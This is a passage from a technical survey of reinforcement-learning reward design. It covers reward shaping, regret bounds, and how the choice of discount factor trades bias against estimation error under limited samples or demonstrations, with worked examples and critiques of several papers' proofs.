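| Same, but −0.7 at 19 subgoals | 0.9510 | Slower than without subgoals |
| Subgoal rewards from the linear program | 0.8232 | Much faster than with equal subgoals |

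The subgoal rewards from the linear program increase closer to the goal, which offsets the discounting. Sowerby and colleagues also used the program to set a separate reward for every state, which lowered the subjective discount to 0.2128. Feedback in every state was not enough by itself, since another reward that was nonzero everywhere but had an action gap close to zero did much worse.

The action gap probably does not explain the whole pattern. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from every action in a state, so it cannot change the gap at the original discount factor. A penalty of 1 per step gives a gap of 0.0485 on the chain, against 0.0024 for a reward of 1 at the goal, but only because the penalty changes the scale of the values. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values under the penalty are 20 times the values under the goal reward, minus 20. Multiplying every reward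 by 20 would not change the choices of a Q-learner that starts from zero and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Subtracting 20 does change them, because negative values encourage exploration, as they did in the hungry-thirsty experiment. Sowerby and colleagues explain the benefit of step penalties the same way, citing a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons. In a deterministic task with a goal, a Q-learner that starts from zero can take time exponential in the number of states if only the goal earns reward. With step penalties, time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states is enough.

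These experiments counted intended actions and used tabular Q-learning on small problems. Sowerby and colleagues report only preliminary results with one other algorithm.

### How many samples can shaping save?

Most of the theory on shaping shows that it leaves the best policy unchanged, and Bahrpeyma notes that little of it shows that shaping saves samples. Laud and DeJong (2003) gave an early account of how it can, based on the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When that number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the environment rather than the size of the whole environment.

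Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, derived a bound on the learner's *regret*, the total reward it loses over all its attempts compared with the best policy. They assume the designer has a guess Ṽ(s) at the optimal value V*(s) of each state, and a factor β such that V*(s) is never more than βṼ(s). They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. They make the size of the bonus depend on Ṽ and cap the learner's estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). The learner therefore uses the guess to direct exploration and does not receive it as a potential-based reward.

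The cap lets the learner abandon parts of the environment early. Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 from the current state, and one action earns nothing immediately and leads to a room with a guessed value of 0.5. If β is 1.5, the room can be worth at most 0.75. After a limited number of visits, the learner stops taking that action, so it no longer visits any state it can reach only through the room. If β is 2, the cap is 1 and the learner cannot rule the room out this way.

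The main term of the bound grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of attempts, so ruling out half the states halves the attempts needed to bring this term down to a given average loss per attempt. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in simulated mazes. The gain was large when the learner started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal at one end, because the guess ruled out the other half. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Moderate errors in the guess made little difference in an open grid, but in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, poor guesses along those paths slowed learning considerably.

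Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, proved a regret bound for potential-based shaping, the method Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Their learner estimates Q-values without building a model of the environment and explores with bonuses. They believe their bound, which depends on the action gaps, is the first of its kind. With their potentials, it is better than the bound for the same learner without shaping.

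### Where the knowledge comes from

A reward that makes a task easy contains part of the task's solution. Anyone who can fill in the last column of the corridor table can read the best action from it and doesn't need to train a learner. In general, finding V* means solving the task under the true reward, which is what takes so many samples.

The experiments above measure how many samples the learner saves, but not the work needed to obtain this knowledge. The linear program of Sowerby and colleagues needs the intended policy and the environment's transition probabilities as inputs. Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by distorting the true V*. For some of its methods, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) explicitly assumes that a teacher who already has the optimal policy and its value function designs rewards for a learner who has neither.

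V* is usually unavailable outside such experiments. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) considers a potential based on V* for training a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The potential would stay high while the proof had no errors and drop sharply at the first mistake. Because the true value function is unavailable, the paper uses this potential only to illustrate a good training signal and claims no guarantee from it.

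A learner could instead use its own current value estimates as the potential, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025). This requires no outside help, but the potential contains only what the learner has already learned from its samples, so it provides the least guidance at the beginning, when guidance would be most useful. Bahrpeyma also cautions that the guarantee of an unchanged best policy does not automatically apply to potentials that depend on the learner's own estimates.

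Partial knowledge of a task from other sources can be much easier to get than a solution. Ng and colleagues built potentials from rough distances to the goal and from lists of subgoals. Recordings of someone performing the task are another source, and they count against the demonstration budget instead of the sample budget. But they can be misleading if the demonstrator reacted to something the recordings don't capture.

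Li and colleagues describe a walking robot that can take small or big steps. The step size that keeps it steady varies at random, and the demonstrator can sense the right size but the learner cannot. For the learner, the true optimal value is 5.0 when the robot is unsteady and 5.5 when it is steady, so the right potential gives it 0.5 for regaining its balance. Recordings of a skilled demonstrator, who always recovers, give a value of 10 in both cases and therefore no reward for regaining balance. Recordings of a bad demonstrator give −23 when unsteady and −42 when steady, and therefore a penalty of 19 for regaining balance. More recordings of the same kind would not correct either estimate. With potential-based shaping at the full horizon, the best policy would stay the same even with this penalty, but learning would be slower. With a discount factor of 0, the best policy would not be guaranteed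 to stay the same.

One remedy is to compute an upper bound on the optimal value instead of an estimate. Whenever the demonstrator did not take an action, the calculation assumes that the action would have earned the highest possible reward and led to the best possible state. The resulting potential is never below the optimal value, but it gives little information about a state in which the demonstrator almost never took one of the actions. That action's value then comes almost entirely from the optimistic assumption, and the bound for the state is the highest value among its actions.

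## How much error in the reward is worth accepting for a given number of samples?

A potential or Q-function built from partial knowledge is usually wrong somewhere, and a reward based on it can have a different best policy from the true reward. Such a reward is still worth using if it reduces estimation error by more than the bias it adds.

### The break-even budget

A model with a single number shows how the trade-off depends on the sample budget. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ, such as how hard to push, and its loss in true reward is (θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value. A learner with M samples ends up with a θ that varies from run to run. If it trains on the true reward, its θ averages θ* and has variance v₀/M. If it trains on a tuned reward, its θ averages θ* + b and has variance v₁/M. The expected loss is the squared shift plus the variance, so it is v₀/M for the true reward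 and b² + v₁/M for the tuned one. The tuned reward is better when

**M < (v₀ − v₁)/b²**

The right-hand side is the break-even budget. The bias, measured as a loss, is b², and the estimation error is v₀/M or v₁/M. With invented values of v₀ = 100, v₁ = 10 and b = 0.3, the break-even budget is 1,000 samples:

| Samples | Loss with the true reward | Loss with the tuned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
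| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.091 |

Halving the shift b would quadruple the break-even budget to 4,000, while eliminating the tuned reward's variance (v₁ = 0) would raise it only to 1,111. For a fixed M, the largest bias worth accepting is (v₀ − v₁)/M, so a designer with ten times as many samples can accept only a tenth of the bias.

Real learners' error does not always shrink in proportion to 1/M, as this model assumes. In Mountain Car, a learner with the true reward may make no progress until it first reaches the top. Sorg's learner that could not see distant worms would have stayed worse than random with any number of samples, so it had no break-even budget. The training reward also affects which states the learner visits, and therefore what data it collects. When there are only a few possible actions, a small error in the reward may change none of the learner's choices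 and do no harm, or it may change one choice and greatly reduce performance. A designer also can't calculate b without knowing the best policy.

### Planning less far ahead than the task requires

The discount factor is convenient for studying the trade-off because it is a single number. Lowering it makes the problem easier to learn but adds bias, because the learner ignores some later rewards.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a learner that first estimates how its environment works and then plans. The learner tries every action in every state n times, treats the observed frequencies of the next states as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for this estimated model. With few samples, some of the frequencies are wrong by chance, and a policy that relies on these errors can look better than the truly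 best policy. A planner with a long horizon is more prone to this overfitting because it chains together many uncertain predictions.

Let γ₀ be the true discount factor and γ the lower one that the planner uses. Jiang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and R_max and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from any starting state is at most

**R_max (γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n]**

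The first term is an upper bound on the bias. A policy that earned R_max at every step would have a discounted return of R_max/(1 − γ₀) at the true discount factor and R_max/(1 − γ) at the lower one. The term is the difference between these returns, the most that the shorter horizon could leave out. It is zero when γ = γ₀.

The second term limits the estimation error, and it comes from four steps:

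1. For a given state, action and policy, the learner predicts the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This prediction averages n samples that lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so its error is probably no more than about that range divided by √n.
2. The limit has to hold for every state, action and candidate policy at once. The logarithm therefore contains the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A| and the number of candidate policies |Π|.
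3. Errors in single predictions add up over the horizon, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).
4. The model can overrate the policy it selects and also underrate the best one, which contributes the factor of 2.

Π is the set of policies that are optimal for a given reward and discount factor under at least one rule for how actions change the state. With a discount factor of 0, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward, whatever happens next, so Π contains only one policy if there are no ties. Jiang and colleagues prove that Π never shrinks as the discount factor rises. Their proof takes an environment where a policy is optimal at a low discount factor and adds a chance of staying in place at every step. This slows the environment down, so a planner with a higher discount factor faces the same problem and chooses the same policy. When the discount factor is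 close to 1, Π contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, if the highest reward isn't available in every state.

As γ rises, the first term falls and the second grows, so the bound is often lowest at an intermediate value of γ. More samples reduce only the second term, which moves the lowest point towards the true discount factor.

### What happened in random environments

To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states. The data consisted of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each environment and amount of data.

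In a typical environment, the loss first fell and then rose as the planner's discount factor increased. The best discount factor was positively correlated with the amount of data in almost every environment. Averaged over all environments, it rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99.

The same pattern appeared in a planner with an accurate simulator but limited computing time. The task was RockSample, a standard test problem with partly hidden states, and the planner estimated the value of each move from 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs. An intermediate planning depth scored highest each time, and the best depth grew with the number of runs. Because the shortage here was of simulated samples, the result suggests that the effect does not depend on one particular way of building a model.

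### The bound gives the direction but not the size

The bound is much too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. If the largest reward is 1 and the true discount factor is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 makes the first term 0.09/(0.01 × 0.1) = 90, so the bound allows a loss of 90 of the possible 100 from the shorter horizon alone. Even a discount factor of 0.98 gives 50. The second term is also too loose. For ten states and two actions, if every policy is a candidate and δ is 0.05, the planner needs about 270,000 samples of each action in each state before this term falls below 100 at the true discount factor. The second term is still positive at a discount factor of 0, although a planner that knows the rewards then makes no estimation error.

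*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compared the bound with actual losses in the same kind of random environment. The bound was lowest at a discount factor of 0 for any n below 50,000, and at the true discount factor for any n above 900,000. Actual losses were lowest at intermediate discount factors with just 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. Fifty runs give an average of 25 steps per state-action pair, so the bound places the trade-off at sample sizes thousands of times too large.

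Bounds for quite different learners have the same form. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) derives one for agents that work in a computer terminal and train on only the first part of each recorded run. Cutting the runs short tightens the bound when it reduces the estimation term by more than it increases the bias. According to the paper, the bound alone does not establish that the true error behaves this way.

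The bound is loose partly because it does not depend on how the environment works. If actions don't affect the next state, a learner loses nothing by looking only at the immediate reward, but the first term of the bound stays the same. In 2016 Jiang, Singh and Tewari published a bias bound that also depends on how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next states and how much the best policy's value differs between states. Suppose that switching actions moves at most a tenth of the probability from some next states to others, and that the values differ by at most 2. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, their formula then gives 16.5 instead of 90.

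*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) tightens this bound and adds a matching one for the estimation error. It also considers learners that cannot see the full state. Such a learner's actions influence its observations at most as much as they influence the underlying state, and often less, so a short horizon may reduce its performance less than the full problem would suggest.

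The random environments in these experiments favour short horizons. Each action can move the learner to any of half the states, so a decision has little influence on what happens ten steps later. In Mountain Car, the effect of a push persists and the reward comes only after a long climb, so a discount factor of 0.5 would be useless.

### When does a lower discount factor help?

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain part of the benefit without referring to planning at all. They examine temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value V(s) of each state under a given policy. After each step it changes V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. Multiplying this expression by γ₀/γ and rearranging gives

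**(γ₀/γ)r + γ₀V(s′) − V(s) − [(γ₀ − γ)/γ]V(s)**

The first three terms are the ordinary correction at the true discount factor, with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the rewards are 10% larger and the pull is 10% of the current estimate. With a suitably adjusted learning rate, the two procedures produce exactly the same estimates at every step. A lower discount factor therefore acts as a *regulariser*, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. Statisticians use similar penalties to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small data set.

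The pull on a state's estimate occurs only when the data include that state, so it is weakest in rarely visited states, where the estimates are least reliable. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for learners that estimate a model. Lowering the discount factor has the same effect on the best policy as adding imaginary observations in which an action leads to every state equally often. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 in effect adds one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. An action with 1,000 real observations therefore gets 100 imaginary ones, while an action with ten gets only one, although its estimate needs the correction more.

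On random 4 × 4 grids, Amit and colleagues found, as expected, that a lower discount factor helped most when data were scarce and visits were spread evenly over the states. It also helped more when a run's starting state affected its later states for longer, because a short record then represents the environment poorly. Rathnam and colleagues also tested whether uneven data had an effect, but their results were inconclusive.

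On the grids, directly penalising the size of the learner's parameters while keeping the discount factor at 0.99 worked about as well as lowering the discount factor. Other kinds of regularisation may therefore provide some of the improvement that Jiang and colleagues attribute to a shorter horizon, without necessarily making the learner short-sighted.

Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using at most 200,000 steps of experience and repeating each experiment 20 times. With 200,000 steps, discount factors around 0.99 were best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, but the results varied widely between robots. The penalty on parameters helped more than the lower discount factor in some tasks and less in others. Amit and colleagues recommend testing several discount factors for each environment and amount of data.

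Lowering the discount factor can also hurt. One task in Rathnam and colleagues' study has a reward of 0.1 at one end of a small grid and 1 at the other. As more of the recorded actions came from the optimal policy, neither a lower discount factor nor the two other regularisers they tested improved the result. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) states more generally that lowering the discount factor is not feasible in long tasks with rare rewards, such as those where the learner must reach a goal. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways shortening the horizon can prevent a learner from identifying the optimal policy from recorded data. This kind of failure is bias, so more data of the same kind would not fix it.

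More data does not always make the full horizon the better choice. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested algorithms that learn from recorded data on data sets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many of them stopped improving well below the best possible performance, and methods that shortened the horizon did substantially better. In the simple model, the true objective eventually becomes the better choice because the estimation error is assumed to shrink to zero. These algorithms had errors over long horizons that extra data did not remove, so their break-even budget, if they had one, was larger than even these data sets.

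### Replacing the distant future with a guess

A lower discount factor discards later rewards. Cheng and colleagues replace them with the guess h by training on r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) with a discount factor of λγ. Setting h to zero is the same as just lowering the discount factor.

For this family of rewards, the final loss splits exactly into two parts. Let V be a value in the original problem and Ṽ a value in the altered one, with a star for the best policy and π for the learner's policy. Let d₀ be the distribution of starting states and dπ the discounted distribution of states that π visits. The learner's loss, V*(d₀) − Vπ(d₀), is then the sum of

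**regret = λ[Ṽ*(d₀) − Ṽπ(d₀)] + [(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)] × [Ṽ*(dπ) − Ṽπ(dπ)]**

**bias = [V*(d₀) − Ṽ*(d₀)] + [γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)] × 𝔼[h(s′) − Ṽ*(s′)]**

The regret comes from solving the altered problem imperfectly, so it plays the role of the estimation error. It is zero if the learner finds the best policy for the altered problem. Its second half covers the states the learner visits along the way. The bias comes from the altered problem itself. Its last term also averages over the states the learner visits, so unlike b² in the simple model, it can change with the policy.

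When λ = 1, the bias is zero and the loss is entirely regret. When λ = 0 and h is the optimal value function V*, the training reward is the optimal Q-function. The learner's best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value, which is worth V*(s), so Ṽ* equals V* and both brackets in the bias are zero. With h = V*, the bias is also zero for every λ in between, because the reward includes a fraction 1 − λ of the next state's optimal value and the learner's look-ahead adds the remaining fraction λ.

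With an imperfect guess, the bias depends on λ. Cheng and colleagues show that if h is within ε of V* in every state, after adding any constant to h, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this limit is 10,000ε when λ = 0 and about 35ε when λ = 0.95. (This bound is loose too. It still gives ε when λ = 1, where the bias is exactly zero.)

The direction of the errors in h also matters. A guess that is too high for a bad state gives the learner a reason to go there. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend guesses for which, in every state, at least one action's immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is no lower than the guess for the current state. The value function of any policy meets this condition. With such a guess, only underestimates along the best policy's path can add bias. The short-sighted policy's values in their ten-state chain meet the condition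 but were a bad guess because they were too low along that path.

### Shorter horizons with a guess in simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested the method 30 times on each of five simulated robot tasks. They used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and raised λ towards 1 during training so that the learner gradually relied less on the guess. In one task, the reward was −1 per step until a robot arm reached its target, and h was based on the distance to the target. Soft actor-critic struggled to learn this task from the true reward, with or without potential-based shaping from the same guess, while the new method reached the best performance much faster.

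In the other four tasks, they estimated h from recorded runs of partly trained policies. The method learned faster than the same algorithm without it, although the gain was small for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and the swimming robot may have settled on a worse policy. With h set to zero, the method only lowered the discount factor, and it did no better than a learner that began by imitating the same recordings. Cheng and colleagues had already chosen the best ordinary discount factor for each task, which may be why lowering it further without an estimate of h did not help.

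For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, a nearly constant λ of 0.95 worked best, and performance fell when λ was above 0.98. If the original discount factor is 0.99, a λ of 0.95 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17. A λ closer to 1 would have introduced less bias, so the result supports accepting some bias. But the learning curves don't include the samples behind the recordings or the runs Cheng and colleagues used to choose each task's λ schedule.

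### When demonstrations are scarce

Too few demonstrations can make a learned reward wrong, however many samples the learner has afterwards. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) examines which discount factor is best when the designer must infer the reward from N expert samples. In this setting the learner knows how actions change the state, so the sample budget M doesn't matter.

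Their bound closely resembles that of Jiang and colleagues:

**[2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N] + R_max (γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]**

γ is the discount factor that the designer uses to infer the reward and to compute a policy from it. The first term is meant to bound the error from scarce demonstrations and falls as N grows. The second is the same bound as before on the loss from a short horizon, so it is again 90 out of a possible 100 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9.

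The proof of the first term has several gaps. Xu and colleagues state that at a discount factor of 0, Π contains a single policy, as it does for Jiang and colleagues. But Jiang and colleagues fix the reward and let the environment vary, whereas Xu and colleagues fix the environment and define Π as all policies that are optimal for at least one reward with a unique best immediate action in each state. The proof in their appendix considers only one such reward. By their definition, every deterministic policy belongs to Π at a discount factor of 0, because a reward of 1 for the policy's own action and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal at every discount factor. This is another form of the copying reward from Mountain Car. Π is therefore the same size at every discount factor. Jiang and colleagues had warned that their count would fail in this way if the reward could vary.

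The dependence on N is also doubtful. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far a quantity calculated from N independent samples can stray from its average. Xu and colleagues assume that a single sample can change the quantity by up to R_max/(1 − γ), however many samples there are. Under that assumption the bound grows in proportion to √N, as they derive in their appendix, but the bound in their main text shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. They explain the difference in the appendix by arguing that large errors become less likely as N grows, but the bound is already stated for a fixed probability of error.

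This quantity is always zero in this setting. It measures actions that the estimated expert takes and the real expert does not. The demonstrations contain only the real expert's actions, and the estimate leaves unvisited states blank, so no such action can appear. The true reward therefore always fits the demonstrations, even if there are very few of them. But many wrong rewards also fit, and the bound does not cover the risk that the algorithm selects one of them.

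### Four grid tasks

The case for a shorter horizon with few demonstrations therefore rests on the experiments of Xu and colleagues. They used four kinds of grid task with nine actions and a 10% chance of a random move. Two kinds gave rewards only at goals, with four goals on a 10 × 10 grid or six on a 15 × 15 grid. In the other two, the reward was a simple or more complicated function of the colours of nearby objects. The true discount factor was 0.99. They tested ten random environments of each kind and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert.

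With a method based on Ng and Russell's linear program, the best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data. With few demonstrations, raising the discount factor first reduced the number of errors, then increased it sharply. A maximum-entropy method gave similar curves when the number of steps was varied up to a true horizon of 20.

As the amount of data grew, the best discount factor started high, dropped sharply and then rose gradually, whereas the bound suggests that it would only rise. Xu and colleagues explain that with very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps the learner generalize to states the expert never visited, and that this matters more than overfitting. The shortest horizon may therefore not be the safest choice for a designer with only a handful of demonstrations.

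The experiments have two limitations. The error count treats every action that differs from the expert's the same, whether it is just as good or disastrous. For the maximum-entropy method, Xu and colleagues also recorded new demonstrations for each horizon while keeping the total number of states constant. For example, 100 states make up five runs of 20 steps or 20 runs of five steps, each from a random starting state. Shorter horizons therefore came with more varied data, which may explain part of their advantage.

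### Choosing the discount factor from the data

Since none of these bounds can be used to select a discount factor, the practical alternative is cross-validation. Xu and colleagues inferred a reward from 80% of the demonstrations at each of 20 discount factors, then kept the discount factor whose policy best matched the expert's actions in the remaining 20%. This worked nearly as well as choosing the discount factor with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and clearly better than using 0.99.

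Jiang and colleagues obtained similar results for planning with an estimated model. They used cross-validation to choose the discount factor. They split the data into three parts and, for each part in turn, planned with a model built from the other two and evaluated the policy in a model built from that part. In 10,000 random environments, no single discount factor was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best one for each amount. They warn that a model built from a small part of the data can systematically misjudge a policy's value, for example because it makes the environment look less random than it is.

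Jiang and colleagues score each policy by the true reward at the true discount factor, while Xu and colleagues score it by its agreement with the expert. If the expert is the mediocre driver from Mountain Car, Xu and colleagues' procedure selects the discount factor that best reproduces mediocre driving. The selection also does not depend on how many samples the learner will have when it trains on the inferred reward, so the discount factor would be the same for a learner with 1,000 steps as for one with a million.

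## How can a reward be fitted to a sample budget from demonstrations?

Unlike Xu and colleagues, Damiani and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, July 2022) take the sample budget M into account when they fit a reward and a discount factor to demonstrations. Their method needs only recorded steps and the expert's policy. It never trains a learner on a candidate reward, which was the most demanding part of the searches by Singh, Sorg and their colleagues.

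### The ideal program

Damiani and colleagues start from the problem they would like to solve:

**min over r, γ of max over π of ‖Qᴱ[true] − Qπ[true]‖**

**where π is greedy for some Q̂ with ‖Q̂ − Q\*[r, γ]‖ ≤ ε(M, γ)**

The designer chooses the training reward r from a set of available rewards, together with a discount factor γ. Q\*[r, γ] is the optimal Q-function for that choice. After M samples, the learner has an estimate Q̂ of this function, and with high probability its error is at most ε(M, γ). The learner then follows a policy π that is greedy with respect to Q̂. In the first line, the double bars measure the distance between the Q-functions of π and the expert's policy πE, both under the true reward and the true discount factor.

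Damiani and colleagues assume the expert is optimal under the true reward, so the distance to the expert is the learner's final loss. If ε were zero, only bias would remain. A larger ε allows more estimates and therefore more policies, some of them worse.

The program uses the worst of these policies because the designer must choose the reward before the learner collects its samples, without knowing which estimate will result. In the four-state corridor, where the goal is on the right, the optimal Q-values for going right exceed those for going left by 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19. Suppose M samples leave an error of up to 0.05 in each value. The estimate for left can then be 0.05 too high while the estimate for right is 0.05 too low. Their combined error of 0.1 exceeds the 0.081 gap in state 1, so the learner could choose left there, stay in state 1 forever and lose the full 0.81. With an error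 of at most 0.04, no estimate could change any of the learner's choices, and the worst-case loss would be zero.

Taking the worst case also rules out the zero reward, because every policy is greedy for it, including the worst one.

Other methods take the worst case over the expert's unknown reward instead. Lazzati and Metelli describe one that picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all compatible rewards in a bounded set. They object that this can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. The method of Damiani and colleagues has both problems too, although it takes the worst case over policies.

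### From values to actions

The designer does not know the true reward and so cannot calculate the distance in the ideal program. Damiani and colleagues replace it with the distance between the actions of the two policies, using an inequality that they credit to a 2010 paper by Rachelson and Lagoudakis:

**‖Qᴱ[true] − Qπ[true]‖ ≤ L × average distance between πE(s) and π(s)**

**L = γ₀Lr / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ₀LP(1 + Lπ))]**

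The average is over the states the expert visits, and γ₀ is the true discount factor. Lr, LP and Lπ limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change when their inputs change a little. (Damiani and colleagues print an extra factor of Lπ in the numerator. That would make L zero for any policy that always takes the same action, however far it is from the expert's.)

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If both policies take one definite action in each state, it is the difference between the two actions, so a push of 0.50 and a push of 0.51 are 0.01 apart. Under some other common measures, these two pushes would be as far apart as full-force pushes in opposite directions.

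The inequality guarantees a small loss when the actions are close to the expert's. Actions far from the expert's may also be harmless, but the new objective still penalises them. The objective also no longer contains the true reward, so if the expert is the mediocre driver from Mountain Car, it penalises a policy that drives better.

In many tasks the inequality gives no guarantee. It requires γ₀LP(1 + Lπ) to be below 1. With γ₀ = 0.99 and LP = 1, Lπ has to be below about 0.01, so the policy can barely react to the state. In Mountain Car, the reward jumps at the goal, so no finite Lr exists. Minimising the distance between actions may still be sensible there, but that distance does not bound the loss.

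### From the optimal Q-function to the expert's

The next obstacle is computing Q\*[r, γ], which would mean solving a forward learning problem for every candidate reward. Damiani and colleagues instead use Qᴱ[r, γ], the value, under the candidate reward, of taking an action and then following the expert. To estimate it, the designer only has to evaluate one known policy.

If the reward is compatible with the expert, the expert's behaviour is optimal, so the two functions are equal. But trading off bias against samples requires considering incompatible rewards, and for these, replacing one function with the other can fail badly.

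Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.15 to the corridor's reward whenever the learner moves left in state 1, a move that leaves it there. The expert always goes right, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Left, expert's Q | Right, expert's Q | Left, optimal Q | Right, optimal Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.879 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1.215 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.094 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.215 | 1 |

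According to the expert's Q-function, the bonus makes left the better action only in state 1. But a fully trained learner would go left in all three states, because it could collect the bonus forever. The expert's Q-function doesn't reflect this because it gives the value of moving left once and then following the expert. The program would therefore count one wrong action instead of three, and underestimate the bias of this reward. In other environments it can overestimate the bias.

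For any action, Q\* exceeds the expert's Q by the discount factor γ times the average gap between the next state's optimal value and its value under the expert. Replacing Q\* with the expert's Q is therefore exact for every reward when γ = 0, and it becomes riskier as the horizon grows.

Lazzati and colleagues measure how far a reward is from being compatible using a closely related quantity, the best possible return under that reward minus the expert's return. In their example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake. A reward function that gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1 is incompatible by only 0.01, while one that gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1 is incompatible by 1. A designer could use this measure to check whether the expert's Q-function is a safe substitute. But when the environment's dynamics are unknown, estimating the best possible return requires either exploration or recorded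 data that cover the environment well. Their algorithm for the exploration case interacts with the environment before it evaluates any reward, whereas Damiani and colleagues want to avoid such interaction.

### From greedy policies to policies that seem no worse

Finding the worst greedy policy is difficult when states and actions are continuous. Damiani and colleagues therefore loosen the requirement that the policy be greedy in two steps. They first admit every policy whose action has at least as high an estimated value as the expert's action in every state, a property all greedy policies have. They then require this only on average over a finite set of sampled states.

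This lets a gain in one state offset a loss in another. If the corridor's bonus were 0.26, going left in state 1 would gain 0.179 according to the expert's Q-function, which would offset the loss of 0.171 from going left in state 2, a move that a greedy policy would not make. Because the program searches for the worst policy, admitting more policies can only make it more pessimistic. Here the extra pessimism happens to correct part of the previous mistake, because a fully trained learner would go left in state 2.

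The estimate in this condition is still the one the learner would form from M samples, which do not exist yet. The designer has only N recorded samples. Let Q̂M be an estimate of the expert's Q-function from M samples, with an error of at most ε₁, and let Q̂N be the estimate from the N available samples, with an error of at most ε₂. Each is close to the true Qᴱ, so they can differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂. The condition compares two values, the learner's action and the expert's, and each can be off by this amount. Replacing Q̂M with Q̂N therefore requires a slack of 2ε₁ + 2ε₂:

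**min over θ, γ of max over η of the total distance between πE(s) and πη(s)**

**where the average of Q̂N(s, πη(s)) − Q̂N(s, πE(s)) is at least −(2ε₁ + 2ε₂)**

The total and the average are over the sampled states. The reward is a sum of fixed features weighted by θ, and η denotes the policy's parameters. Both ε₁ and ε₂ must hold for every available reward and discount factor at once. If they fail with probabilities δ₁ and δ₂, the replacement is valid with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂.

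Damiani and colleagues write this condition as a sum over states followed by the slack, with no brackets to show whether the slack is inside the sum. The proof works only if the slack counts once per state, as it does in the average above. With 200 sampled states, counting it once for the whole sum would make it 200 times too small.

### What the error terms imply about the budget

For the two errors, Damiani and colleagues assume

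**ε₁ = γc₁ / [(1 − γ)√M]  and  ε₂ = γc₂ / [(1 − γ)√N]**

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the environment and the estimation method. The discount factor has a large effect. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises γ/(1 − γ) from 9 to 99, which is 11 times as much. The errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so keeping them equal takes 11² = 121 times as many. If c₁ = 1, an ε₁ of 0.1 requires the following budgets:

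| Discount factor | γ/(1 − γ) | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8,100 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 980,100 |

The constants c₁ and c₂ are hard to know in practice. Only the ratio c₁/√M matters, so setting c₁ ten times too high produces the reward for a budget a hundred times smaller than the real one. The two budgets enter the program only through the sum c₁/√M + c₂/√N, so scarce demonstrations and scarce forward samples have the same effect on the chosen reward, although they are different problems for a designer. Damiani and colleagues point out that M and N are numerically interchangeable, and in their linear-quadratic experiments they set M to infinity and gave N a finite value.

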